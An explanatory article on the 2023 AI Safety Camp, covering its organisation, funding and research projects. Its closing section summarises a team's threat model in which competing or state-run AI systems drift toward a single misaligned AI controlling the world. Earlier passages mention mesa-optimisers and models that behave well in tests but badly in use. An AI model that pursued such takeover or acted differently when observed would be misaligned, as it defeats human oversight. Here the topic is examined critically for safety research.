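# AI Safety Camp 8, the 2023 virtual edition

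## What was AI Safety Camp 8 and how did it work?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme in which people new to AI safety join a small team and try a research project. AI safety here means work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The programme began in 2018 and has relied heavily on volunteers. Its eighth edition, AISC8, ran online and part-time from 4 March to 18 June 2023. Linda Linsefors, Kristi Uustalu and Remmelt Ellen organised the camp, which offered fourteen projects.

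The camp is for people who have read about AI safety but never done research on it. In the comments on a later funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors wrote that some come from introductory courses, while others are professionals with useful skills but little contact with the field. Linsefors considers moving from study to research a big step, one that many alumni would have taken later, or never, without the camp. More selective programmes such as MATS, which pairs fellows with established mentors and is mostly full-time, take only a fraction of the people who could benefit. Linsefors estimated that they leave out hundreds of people worth mentoring and dozens able to mentor them. Those are an organiser's estimates, but the number of applications to AISC shows that the demand was real.

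### Earlier editions

The first three camps were retreats of about ten days. According to AI Safety Camp's record of its editions, 20 people met in Gran Canaria in April 2018, 27 near Prague that October and 28 in Madrid in spring 2019. Participants prepared online beforehand, and those in the Prague camp spent seven weeks in study groups of three to five. The retreats cost between €547 and €750 per participant.

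The fourth camp was planned for Toronto in May 2020. When the pandemic struck, the organisers moved it online at short notice and kept it at ten days. Ellen, who helped launch the first camp, later called the Madrid and Toronto editions the two lowest in quality, both run on very small budgets. Moving online saved money. The organisers had raised about $40,000 for AISC4 and spent $11,162, and they used the remainder to pay for AISC5, for which they raised no new money.

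AISC5 spread the work over four months so that people could fit it around a job or a degree, and the later online editions did the same. One AISC5 team produced what is probably the camp's best-known result. The team tested agents that had been trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Jacob Pfau, a member of that team, returned to lead a project in AISC8.

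Unlike earlier camps, AISC7 was a small, invitation-only retreat, held near Prague from 9 to 18 October 2022 with eleven people on site and one working remotely. The table omits it because nobody could apply.

| Edition | Dates | Applicants | People who joined | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | 39 | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | 229 | 45 | 13 |
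| AISC8 | 4 March–18 June 2023 | 219 | 65 | 16 |

The figures come from the organisers' record, except for the AISC8 dates, and the team counts may be unreliable. Twelve teams for AISC5 would mean fewer than two people in each, and only six teams presented work at its end. The AISC8 row counts only team members, not project leads. Applications rose almost sixfold between 2021 and 2022 and then held steady. Such discrepancies are too small to explain that rise.

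### Research leads instead of mentors

In AISC6, the topics came from mentors. In *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, adamShimi (2021) invited people to work on open problems "proposed and supervised by mentors", including John Wentworth and Beth Barnes, who research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Teams of beginners gained a good deal from this supervision, but the camp's growth was limited by how much time a few busy mentors could spare.

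Admissions were a second bottleneck. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a later appeal to donors, the organisers called reviewing team applications the most time-consuming part of running the camp. Projects called for specific skills, and reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant had them, though the person who came up with the project usually knew.

AISC8 dealt with both problems by having people lead the projects they proposed. Anyone with some research experience could submit a proposal. If it was accepted, they became the project's research lead, chose the team and worked in it. For the next edition, the organisers specified that a year of a PhD, a completed AI safety research programme or an internship at a safety organisation was enough experience, and that they would consider other experience too.

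In the same comment thread, Linsefors raised the worry that this arrangement would have inexperienced mentors leading inexperienced participants. Linsefors answered that research leads are not mentors and have a much easier job. A mentor has to give a junior researcher general guidance, whereas a lead has to know, plan and carry out one project. The organisers also required every lead to write a project plan, with help where necessary, and to take an active part in the work. The lead's extra hours were meant to make up for some of the missing experience.

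The answer is convincing about labour, because many more people can run one project than can supervise a beginner's whole development. It is weaker on quality, because a team with no senior researcher may spend months on a poor question before anyone notices, and the main safeguard, the organisers' review of the plan, was deliberately permissive. Linsefors, describing the edition after AISC8, wrote of accepting any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could reduce AI risk and no large downside. The plans also had to include enough detail for applicants to judge a project for themselves. For AISC8, the organisers admitted 14 of 22 would-be leads, four of them alumni of earlier camps.

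Some of the fourteen were well past the beginner stage. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), list individual grants to three of them:

- Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 in October 2022 to continue research begun at MATS.
- Paul Bricman received $50,182 that November for work on AI safety through debate between language models.
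- Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 in March 2023, the month the camp opened, to develop ways of making language models useful for alignment research.

The camp gave these three leads additional people for work that a funder was already backing. Two other leads, Linsefors and Ellen, were camp organisers.

### From proposal to presentation

On 5 January 2023, the organisers posted the accepted proposals on the camp's website and opened applications. They advertised the list on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read. The call, *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* (2023), gave people two weeks to apply. In it, the organisers asked for a few clear arguments for working on a particular topic and welcomed backgrounds such as cybersecurity and cognitive science. Some projects required no experience of AI safety, mathematics or machine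 learning.

After the 19 January deadline, the organisers made a first selection. The research leads then interviewed candidates and picked their teams, and all applicants were due an answer by 1 March. People could apply to several projects, and could join more than one if each lead accepted them and they could show they had the time.

The teams began work at an opening weekend on 4 and 5 March. Each team then met weekly, set its own hours, and used Slack, Google Docs and Zoom. All the teams were to present their results at a closing weekend on 17 and 18 June.

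Every team had three kinds of member:

- The research lead guided the project, kept track of milestones and set a new course when the plan failed. The lead also did research like everyone else.
- The team coordinator scheduled meetings and checked how people were getting on with their tasks. This was a light duty on most projects, and the lead could take it on.
- The other members worked under these two. Leads chose them for their skills, their grasp of the topic and the time they could commit.

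Everyone promised to work at least ten hours a week, including the weekly meeting. Over fifteen weeks, that adds up to about 150 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. This is enough time for a literature review or a first round of experiments, but little time for people still learning the subject to finish a paper.

### The fourteen projects

The organisers sorted the projects into six categories. The table shortens the longest titles.

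| Category | Project | Research lead |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise AGI dynamics | Uncertainty → Soft Optimization | Jeremy Gillen |
| | Inquire into Uncontrollable Dynamics of AGI | Remmelt Ellen |
| | Positive Attractors and Inherently Interpretable Architectures | Robert Kralisch |
| Investigate transformer models | Cyborgism | Nicholas Kees Dupuis |
| | Understanding Search in Transformers | Michael Ivanitskiy |
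| | Interdisciplinary Investigation of DebateGPT | Paul Bricman |
| Finetune language transformers | Does Introspective Truthfulness Generalize in LMs? | Jacob Pfau |
| | Inducing Human-Like Biases in Moral Reasoning LMs | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea |
| Create annotation tools | Behavioral Annotation Framework | Eleanor "Nell" Watson |
| Review and analyse literature | How Should Machines Learn from Default Options? | En Qi Teo |
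| | Literature Review of the Neurological Basis of Human Values and Preferences | Linda Linsefors |
| | Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery | Eleni Angelou |
| Propose public policy/communication | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI Regulation | Koen Holtman |
| | Developing Specific Failure Stories about Uncontrollable AI | Karl von Wendt |

Several of the titles use terms that need explaining. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. LMs are language models, and a transformer is the neural network design behind current ones. Fine-tuning a model means training it further for a narrower purpose. Soft optimisation means using some rule to choose a good enough option instead of the one that scores highest on a measure that may be wrong. Cyborgism is the proposal that people extend their own thinking by closely steering base models,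 which only continue text. DebateGPT was a language model that Bricman had tried to train by rewarding it for winning debates against itself.

The projects included experiments on small networks, draft text for European safety standards, and an argument that nobody can control AGI. Ellen led the last of these, while Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible. The organisers therefore disagreed about the field's most basic question, and they accepted projects from both sides.

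### Applicants and participants

AISC8 drew 219 applications to join teams, which led to 118 interviews and 81 acceptances. Of those accepted, 65 people, or about four in five, took up their places. With the 14 leads, the teams had 79 members. Another 38 people contributed as external collaborators, who were not counted as team members. The number of participants is therefore 65, 79 or 117, depending on whether leads and external collaborators are included, and the choice affects per-participant comparisons with other programmes.

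The sources disagree on the number of teams. The organisers' record lists 16, but *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) reported in September that 14 had formed. One or two projects may have split, as two did in the following edition, but the record doesn't mention any splits for AISC8. Fourteen is the safer number because it matches the number of advertised projects and admitted leads. The organisers' later total of 74 teams over eight editions still relies on the higher number, since it adds up only with 16 teams for AISC8 and the doubtful 12 for AISC5.

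The start dates also conflict. The record lists 4 January, two months before the opening weekend in the announcement. Applications opened on 5 January, so the record's dates probably include the recruitment period.

### The lost grant and the running costs

The organisers said in the announcement that participants might work unpaid because a confirmed grant had fallen through. They wrote that another grantmaker was considering a replacement grant. If it was approved, team members could opt in to payments of at least $500 a month before tax, rising to $2,000 for full-time work.

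The announcement did not name the funder that dropped out. It was plausibly the FTX Future Fund, but this is unconfirmed. The fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and had supported much work on AI safety. AISC had taken FTX money, and the organisers froze $255,000 of it in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back. They also withheld the stipends they had promised for AISC7. Early in 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, to replace their FTX funds, and it declined. The frozen funds do not confirm that the Future Fund was the funder that dropped out, because AISC had already received that money, and a grant that falls through has normally not been paid.

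The replacement is just as hard to identify. Bergal and colleagues list a $72,500 LTFF grant to Ellen for participant stipends at the 2023 virtual camp. They date the decision to December 2022, but in their January announcement the organisers still described the replacement as under evaluation. Either the announcement was out of date or the organisers were waiting for someone else.

The camp spent $30,750 on stipends, a sum the organisers noted they had restricted, and $683 on operations. At the advertised minimum rate, the stipend money would have supported 17 or 18 of the 79 people for the full three and a half months.

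The recorded cost was $383 per participant. At that rate, total spending would cover 82 people, three more than the leads and team members combined. The record contains no explanation for the difference. Divided among only the 65 team members, total spending was $484 each.

Both figures leave out the organisers' pay, which would have been the largest item. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers budgeted $7,000 per organiser per month. Their bare minimum for running an edition was $56,000, which covers two people for four months. Adding $56,000 to the AISC8 accounts would bring the cost to about $1,100 for each of the 79. AISC8 had three organisers. In June 2023, the month the camp closed, they had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff.

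## What did the teams working with language models find and build?

Six AISC8 teams trained or tested language models, or built tools for working with them. Understanding Search in Transformers has the longest publication record of the six. Michael Ivanitskiy led it while writing a thesis at the Colorado School of Mines.

### Why look for search inside a network?

A chess program searches for a move by generating the options, following each one forward and keeping the one that scores best. A programmer wrote that procedure and chose the score. A neural network could learn a search procedure in training without anyone designing it, and the goal of that search might differ from the one its developers intended. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimisation. They worry that such a network would behave well in training, where the two goals lead to the same actions, and badly in new situations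 where they don't. Finding the search procedure might help researchers fix this. If the network stored its goal separately, they could try to locate the goal and replace it.

The project grew out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. While working there, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who later led AISC8's Cyborgism project, and the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), which discusses how to tell whether a transformer performs search. Ivanitskiy commented on their draft. On a project page, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy describes the camp project as a continuation of work with both of them at Conjecture. The projects that Ivanitskiy and Dupuis led at the camp nevertheless look unrelated.

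The transformer's design gave good reason to doubt that it would search at all. It passes each token (a unit of text) through a fixed number of layers, and no layer can send results back to itself, so a long chain of steps doesn't fit into one pass. NicholasKees and janus acknowledged that transformers might rely on a large collection of rules of thumb instead, and suggested training some on tasks that seem to need search, such as mazes or chess.

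Mazes suit the purpose well because the correct answer is easy to compute, a program can generate millions of examples, and small networks can learn the task on modest hardware. Researchers can also change the size or layout of the mazes after training to test whether what the network learned still works.

### How a maze becomes text

The team's networks received each maze as a sequence of tokens rather than a picture. The maze was a grid, and each cell had its own token, such as (3,3). The input listed every pair of cells with an open passage between them, in random order, with a semicolon after each pair. If a pair of neighboring cells was missing from the list, there was a wall between them. The input then gave the starting cell, the target cell and a marker for the start of the path. The network had to write out the shortest route, one cell at a time.

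A 6×6 maze with no loops has 35 passages. Each takes four tokens (two cells, a connecting symbol and the semicolon), so the list alone is 140 tokens long. The cell names are arbitrary labels to the network, so it has to learn from the examples that (0,0) is next to (0,1).

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes maze-dataset, the software that produces these mazes. It offers several generation methods. One makes a maze with exactly one route between any two cells. Another does the same, then opens extra passages at random, which creates loops. The package can output the same maze as text or as an image, so researchers can give it to different kinds of network. It also stores the settings behind each dataset, which helps researchers change one property of the mazes while holding the rest fixed.

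The library remained in use after the camp. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) used it to test image-based maze solvers on mazes unlike their training data. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites a 2025 publication of the library and describes the team's findings about maze-solving transformers, but credits the earliest of them to a different group, Nolte and colleagues.

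### What the first networks learned

The main paper appeared in December 2023. All nine members of the camp team are among the twelve authors of *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023). They concentrated on two networks:

- "Hallway" had about 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained only on mazes without forks.
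- "Jirpy" had about 9.6 million and trained on mazes with many forks.

Both are tiny beside commercial language models. The table gives a selection of their 2023 results on mazes they had not trained on.

| Network | Test mazes | Exactly the shortest path | Path crossed no walls | Ended at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 6×6, no forks | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% |
| Hallway | 6×6, forks | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% |
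| Jirpy | 6×6, forks | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| Jirpy | 7×7, forks | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |

Jirpy did well on 6×6 mazes, the largest it had trained on in dense form. It still ended at the target in almost every 7×7 maze, but in at least two-thirds of them it passed through a wall to get there. It had evidently learned to reach the target more reliably than to avoid walls.

The team used linear probes to find out whether the networks stored that layout. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. The team took the list R at the token that marks the start of the path, because by then the network has processed the whole maze. For each of the four directions from every cell, they trained a probe p, a list of the same length. If the dot product R · p exceeded 0.5, the probe predicted a wall in that direction. Together, the probes can be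 used to redraw the maze from the numbers at that one token.

This worked for jirpy. The probes were most accurate at the second layer, where they correctly identified more than 90% of walls and openings. The score is slightly inflated because the outer walls never change, so a probe for one of them can be right by always predicting a wall. In a 6×6 grid, one probe in six is for an outer wall. Hallway developed no clear map of this kind, which makes sense because it had never needed to choose between branches. Some other networks in the team's trials solved mazes well without a map that probes could read, but the very best had one.

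The team found other traces of the maze's geometry, including similar internal representations for neighbouring cells, even though the cells' names didn't indicate their position. In the hallway model, the team also identified an "adjacency head". Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that control how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, and this head gave most weight to cells one open step from the current position.

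The paper shows a stored map and a component that helps with following a path, but not a search algorithm. Before they had results, the team listed signs of search they hoped to find, including exploring several routes in parallel and eliminating dead ends. They also hoped eventually to change a network's goal from the inside. The paper demonstrates none of these. Jirpy chose the correct first step in 86.7% of the 6×6 mazes with forks, so something in it must track where branches lead, but that could be a search or a set of learned shortcuts. In a proposal for the 2024 camp, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the group was still asking whether internal search and goals exist in such networks "at all".

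### Does the network use its map?

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. NicholasKees and janus had warned about this in 2022 with a chess example, in which a probe that seems to detect how safe the king is may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board. In the 2023 paper, the probes and the networks' performance improved together during training, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues called "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map affects behaviour. A better test is to alter the map and see whether the path changes to match.

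Three members of the camp team and five other researchers managed this a year later in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They trained two larger networks, "Stan" and "Terry", with about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's place in the text. Stan learned a separate code for each position, and Terry used a formula for relative distance.

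The researchers first traced how the map forms. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's move information about each pair of connected cells onto the semicolon that follows it. Together, the semicolons hold the maze's layout for later layers to use.

Next they trained a sparse autoencoder on the numbers at this point in each network. This is a second network that breaks an internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Terry had one feature for each passage in the maze. Stan used two for each, one specific to the passage and a general one for semicolons. That may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps had failed, since changing a single direction found by a probe would have disturbed both features.

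Finally, the researchers switched features on or off and let the network continue. When they switched on the feature for a passage that wasn't in Terry's maze, Terry could produce a route through that passage. Adding a passage this way worked in 35% of cases in Stan, even though Stan failed when the text itself listed more passages than its training mazes had.

Spies and colleagues concluded that adding a passage works better than removing one, but the evidence comes only from Terry. All the removal tests on Stan failed, and they couldn't have succeeded because they began with mazes that had one passage too many for Stan to solve.

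The paper shows that these networks use their maps, which the probes had left uncertain. Spies and colleagues presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Researchers have not yet explained how the later layers turn a map into a route. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) comes closer to that kind of explanation for another puzzle, Sudoku. It describes a network trained on Sudoku that organises the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell, and it identifies individual neurons that carry out one simple type of deduction. The maze project was also looking for a mechanism behind a step of reasoning but has not yet found one.

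### Cyborgism

Kees Dupuis's project tried to change how people use existing language models. In its approach, the person steering the model keeps control of planning and goals. Supporters of this approach prefer base models to chat assistants. Developers usually tune assistants with human ratings, which tends to make the assistants' answers more alike. Base models give more varied answers, but often respond to a plain question by changing the subject or asking another question.

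Loom, an interface that janus built, makes base models easier to handle. *the compleat cybornaut*, a guide that Kees Dupuis and two co-authors published in 2023, explains the routine:

1. The user writes an opening. Dialogues work well, because base models stay coherent when they have an example to continue.
2. Loom requests perhaps five to ten continuations and displays them as branches of a tree.
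3. The user discards the weak branches and extends the promising ones, with fewer than three continuations at a time after the first few levels.
4. If the text becomes dull, the user can add a sentence or raise the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. Much above 1, it turns into gibberish.

The text on the chosen branch becomes part of the input for the next continuation, so choosing a branch steers the model even if the user types nothing more. The method suits fiction, where an odd turn can pass for a plot twist. It suits scientific papers less, because one false claim makes further bad claims more likely. Users also need to know their subject well enough to catch invented facts. The guide acknowledges that the person may become a bottleneck and that the arrangement could be much less productive than an autonomous agent, which is a serious weakness in a plan to speed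 up alignment research.

The team had eleven members besides the lead and worked mainly with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model. They took on six sub-projects:

- **Scaffold**, under Robert Gambee, simulated the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety posts. Users could enter a hypothetical post and get an idea of the comments it might attract.
- **Cyberduck**, under Henri Lemoine, was a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. It put questions to users as they worked and retrieved related passages from a collection of alignment writing.
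- **Guided text search** was Peter Hrosso's attempt to steer generated text towards a chosen objective, using numerical measures of meaning to decide which continuations to pursue.
- **Blended models** was Simon Celinder's experiment in combining the outputs of several models. The aim was to give a large model the benefits of fine-tuning by tuning only a small one.
- **Writing with GPT** was Kanad Chakrabarti's project. It led to *the compleat cybornaut* and *The Philosophical Cyborg*.
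- **Collective Identity** was a post that members of the team wrote for an alignment contest.

The posts are part of the Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence. Kees Dupuis fell ill at the start of the camp and often had to put other commitments first. This could have ended the project, since the format depends on an active lead. The members kept it going, but the work spread across small prototypes and essays.

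The team apparently never measured whether Loom or any of its own tools made a researcher faster or better. It could have done so even on a small scale, for example by having people do similar tasks with and without Cyberduck. Without such a test, the case for cyborgism rests on the impressions of people who already liked working this way. Kees Dupuis continued to design interfaces, and LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page lists a later one, Pantheon, made with Sofia Vanhanen.

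### Do a model's explanations match its answers?

Jacob Pfau's team studied whether language models give explanations that fit their own answers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. Suppose a model answers 8 and is asked for the rule in a separate conversation, with no record of that answer. "Doubling" would be consistent with its answer, but "the gaps grow by one" would not. If a model fails this test, people can't rely on its explanations to predict its answers.

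All five team members co-wrote the resulting paper, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023). They built sequences from eight types of rule, each a short piece of code with two adjustable constants. In one example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with a second 15 under another. The prompt listed the permitted types of rule and several worked examples. The researchers then checked whether the rule a model gave would produce the next number it had given separately.

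The table shows the 2023 results for three OpenAI models. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on sequences with only one valid continuation, and the last two cover ambiguous sequences.

| Model | Correct rule | Correct next number | Rule and number agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 31.2% | 66.0% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50.3% | 77.6% | 74.7% | 10.0% |
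| gpt-4 | 59.1% | 78.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% |

More capable models were more consistent, and asking them to choose at random between valid answers made little difference. But the models were poor judges of their own consistency. When the researchers showed them their own rules and numbers, the two older models tended to call mismatched pairs consistent, while GPT-4 rejected many pairs that did match.

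The gap between actual and chance agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance figure assumes that a model picks evenly among the valid answers. If one rule is more common in the training data, a model will favour it in both conversations, and the answers will agree without any deeper link between them. The team originally wanted to know whether models explain themselves by introspection, that is, by drawing on the computation behind the answer, but high consistency can't establish that they do.

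The researchers also examined the probabilities that text-davinci-003 assigned to possible next numbers. It nearly always ranked the other correct continuations above every wrong one. A model can therefore give the same answer repeatedly while still assigning some probability to another, which might appear when a user runs it with more randomness. Bartsch and colleagues cautioned that results from integer sequences may not apply to ordinary language, and that OpenAI might have trained its models for consistency without disclosing it.

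### Can brain scans make a model's moral reasoning more human?

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team tried to bring language models closer to human moral thinking by training them on recordings of brain activity. Karpov, Cho and colleagues reported the team's negative result in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024).

The recordings came from a 2013 brain-imaging study in which volunteers read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was on a four-point scale. The team combined the recordings with the everyday-morality questions in ETHICS, a benchmark from 2020. They fine-tuned four models, with 108 million to 864 million parameters, from the BERT family, an older kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They trained some on the ETHICS questions, some on brain data and some on both, over 450 runs in all.

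The researchers compared a model with a brain by fitting a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal state, then testing it on recordings they had held back. The "brain score" is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 would be a perfect match. The largest model scored 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data, a negligible change given that the scores varied by about 0.1. RoBERTa-large, a mid-sized model, fell from 0.173 to 0.156. Adding brain data didn't improve accuracy on the moral questions either.

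The researchers had included brain regions for vision as a control, because moral training should not improve the match there. The models scored no better in the regions associated with moral reasoning than in the visual ones. This suggests that the measure reflected something general about reading a scenario, and that the experiment was a weak test of the original idea. Karpov and colleagues blamed the shortage of data and called for larger datasets. They published the null result and their code, so others can avoid repeating the attempt.

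### DebateGPT and the annotation framework

Before the camp, Paul Bricman had trained DebateGPT using debates in which a program named ArgRank chose the winner by estimating how well each side's statements supported one another. The camp team, which included a philosophy professor, tested ArgRank, the tools it relied on and DebateGPT on purpose-built benchmarks, and also asked whether debate is a sound way to reach the truth. They found fundamental problems with the original proposal. One difficulty is that false statements can also support one another. The work forms two chapters of Bricman's online book of about a hundred pages, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*.

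Nell Watson's team wanted people without technical training to be able to adapt AI models to their own values and culture. Their framework would automatically label the objects, people and settings in an example, and users would then mark what they considered acceptable. The team ran a pilot study to demonstrate the design and had a draft paper and slides by the end of the camp. In their summary, they claimed that the approach could greatly simplify the task for ordinary users, but they gave no supporting figures from the pilot.

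## What did the theory, literature and policy teams produce?

The other eight AISC8 teams produced arguments, literature reviews, stories and draft rules. Koen Holtman's team had the most direct route to practical use, because it wrote text for European AI safety standards and some of the people involved sat on the committee that drafts them.

### Writing text for European standards

The EU's AI Act requires companies to show that they have taken measures to manage the risks of certain high-risk AI systems before deploying them. The Act describes these measures broadly, and technical standards supply the detail, such as which risks a company must look for and what it must document. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the standard's wording can matter as much as the law's.

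The European committee JTC 21 writes these standards. Holtman and some of the project's external collaborators were active members, so they could propose the team's text themselves.

Much of the team's work was turning research on how AI systems might fail into standards that tell a company what to do in terms that someone can check. For example, if researchers find that a model can behave well in tests and badly in use, a clause might require the company to list the differences between its tests and real use, test the important ones and record the results. According to summaries AI Safety Camp (2023) published after the camp, the team's texts mainly covered risk analysis and risk management for general-purpose AI. The team wanted the texts to fit within the legal scope of the Act and still reduce the risk of human extinction. It also coordinated with people drafting similar standards in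 the United States.

Holtman planned a second phase, open to newcomers, for the rest of 2023, and the group continued as the AI Standards Lab. In 2024 the Lab published a catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, which Holtman wrote with several others, including Ariel Gil and Chin Ze Shen from the camp team. It describes technical, operational and social risks from general-purpose AI, and established and experimental ways to manage them. The Lab placed the catalogue in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it. It has no legal force of its own, and its influence depends on how much of it committees and regulators adopt.

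In 2023 the team expected the high-risk duties to apply from 2025 or slightly later. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives standards writers more time, but it also means nobody can yet judge the team's work by its effect on companies.

### When should an agent hold back?

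Jeremy Gillen's team studied what happens when an agent pursues a measure of value that may be wrong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of such proxies, such as measuring test scores when we care about education, or counting steps when we care about health. In one form of Goodhart's law, a proxy can be right on average and still mislead anyone who picks the option with the highest score, because the highest score is especially likely to be an overestimate.

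Soft optimisers are supposed to limit the damage. Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known one, the quantiliser. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. An action that had a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original distribution then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, however high its score. Gillen had already argued for this approach in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposing that an agent should optimise less hard when its measure of value is less reliable.

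The camp team meant to develop variations on the quantiliser but spent most of its time on the more basic question of why an agent should hold back at all when it is uncertain about its goals. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, concluded that it shouldn't if its beliefs are accurate. An agent that knows how reliable the proxy is can discount each score by the right amount and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent may still be unlucky, but no other rule would do better on average with the same information.

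A simple example shows where this fails. Suppose the true values of an agent's options follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy adds independent bell-curve noise with variance n. An option with proxy score u then has an expected true value of u ÷ (1 + n).

The agent has to choose between an uncertain option that scores 4 and a safe option with a known value of 1. If the noise variance is 1, the uncertain option is worth 4 ÷ 2 = 2 on average, so the agent should take it. If the noise variance is 9, the uncertain option is worth 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 on average. An agent that wrongly believes the variance is 1 will still take it, and lose 0.6 on average compared with the safe option. It would accept any score above 2, when it should accept only scores above 10.

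If the agent tossed a coin between the two options, it would lose 0.3 instead of 0.6. But if the noise variance were 1, as the agent believes, tossing the coin would give up 0.5. The coin is therefore better than the uncertain option only if the agent's belief is wrong more than five times in eight, and an agent that knew its belief was that unreliable should simply take the safe option. Maximising is best once the agent accounts properly for its own doubts, so the case for soft optimisation depends on errors that the agent has failed to account for.

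The kind of noise also matters. With the same bell-curve noise on every option, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Fischer and colleagues also tried noise with heavier tails, which produces extreme errors more often. When they drew the size of the noise at random for each option in one set-up, very high scores mostly reflected large errors, and options with modest scores were better on average. With several separate sources of error, the expected value rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased.

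In practice, nobody can give an agent perfect beliefs. The best actions often lie where designers have little data, so the agent must rely on prior assumptions about how far to trust the proxy. Its estimate of value is then a second proxy with its own errors, and maximising it runs into Goodhart's law again. Abram Demski had made this point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrawing an earlier claim that correct reasoning about probability would solve the problem. Fischer and colleagues added that giving the agent beliefs about its own beliefs would only recreate the problem at a higher level.

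These results narrow the case for soft optimisation. Its supporters need to show that a particular rule limits the harm from mistaken beliefs without giving up too much when the beliefs are right. The team had not tested this before it reported. A reader commenting on the *AISC team report* preferred to give the agent deliberately cautious assumptions and try to prove a limit on how badly the proxy can mislead it. People later disagreed about how productive the team had been, but it did show that uncertainty alone does not justify restraint.

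### Learning what people value

An agent's beliefs about human values have to come from somewhere, and two of the literature projects examined possible sources.

Linda Linsefors's team reviewed research on how the brain represents values, hoping to help people build AI that cares about humans. According to AI Safety Camp, the team studied levels ranging from chemical transmitters and single neurons to social behaviour. Mateusz Bagiński, a team member, wrote a separate post, *"Wanting" and "liking"* (2023), on the difference between being driven to get something and enjoying it. The difference matters for alignment because an AI that learned only from what people pursue could mistake a craving for a value.

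En Qi Teo's team worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers people's preferences from their choices. These algorithms assume that people choose what is best for them, but people often accept a default, such as a suggested tip, without much thought. The team proposed a model that gives less weight to such choices and suggested ways to estimate how much attention a person had paid. Attention matters because some people keep the default after careful thought, and their choices are good evidence of what they want.

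### Stories about losing control

Karl von Wendt's team wanted to describe in concrete terms how people might lose control of AI. It began by outlining possible ways this could happen. *Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, distinguishes AI that acts on its own from AI that works as part of a company or state, with people supplying the goals and plans. It also distinguishes a world with several competing systems from one that a single system dominates. Together, these distinctions give four possible situations.

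They argue that three of the four are unstable and tend towards the last, a single misaligned AI in control of the world. They call this the singleton attractor hypothesis. They say rival AIs have reason to cooperate only while each can do something the others can't. If one improves faster than the rest and has no upper limit, it can acquire every skill its rivals have and no longer needs them. A company or government that dominates through AI is also unstable, because its leaders rely more and more on the AI's decisions until they are figureheads.

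The hypothesis depends heavily on AI systems being able to keep improving without limit and at different speeds. If shortages of chips or electricity held back the leader, its rivals might keep enough of an advantage to make cooperation worthwhile. The map also starts from the assumptions that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be uncontrollable, and that this will happen before anyone knows how to give it a provably good goal. It offers little to persuade someone who doubts those assumptions. One route to disaster needs neither of them, because even a docile AI could cause one by accident, for example through a hacking attack that destroys far more of a network than anyone intended.

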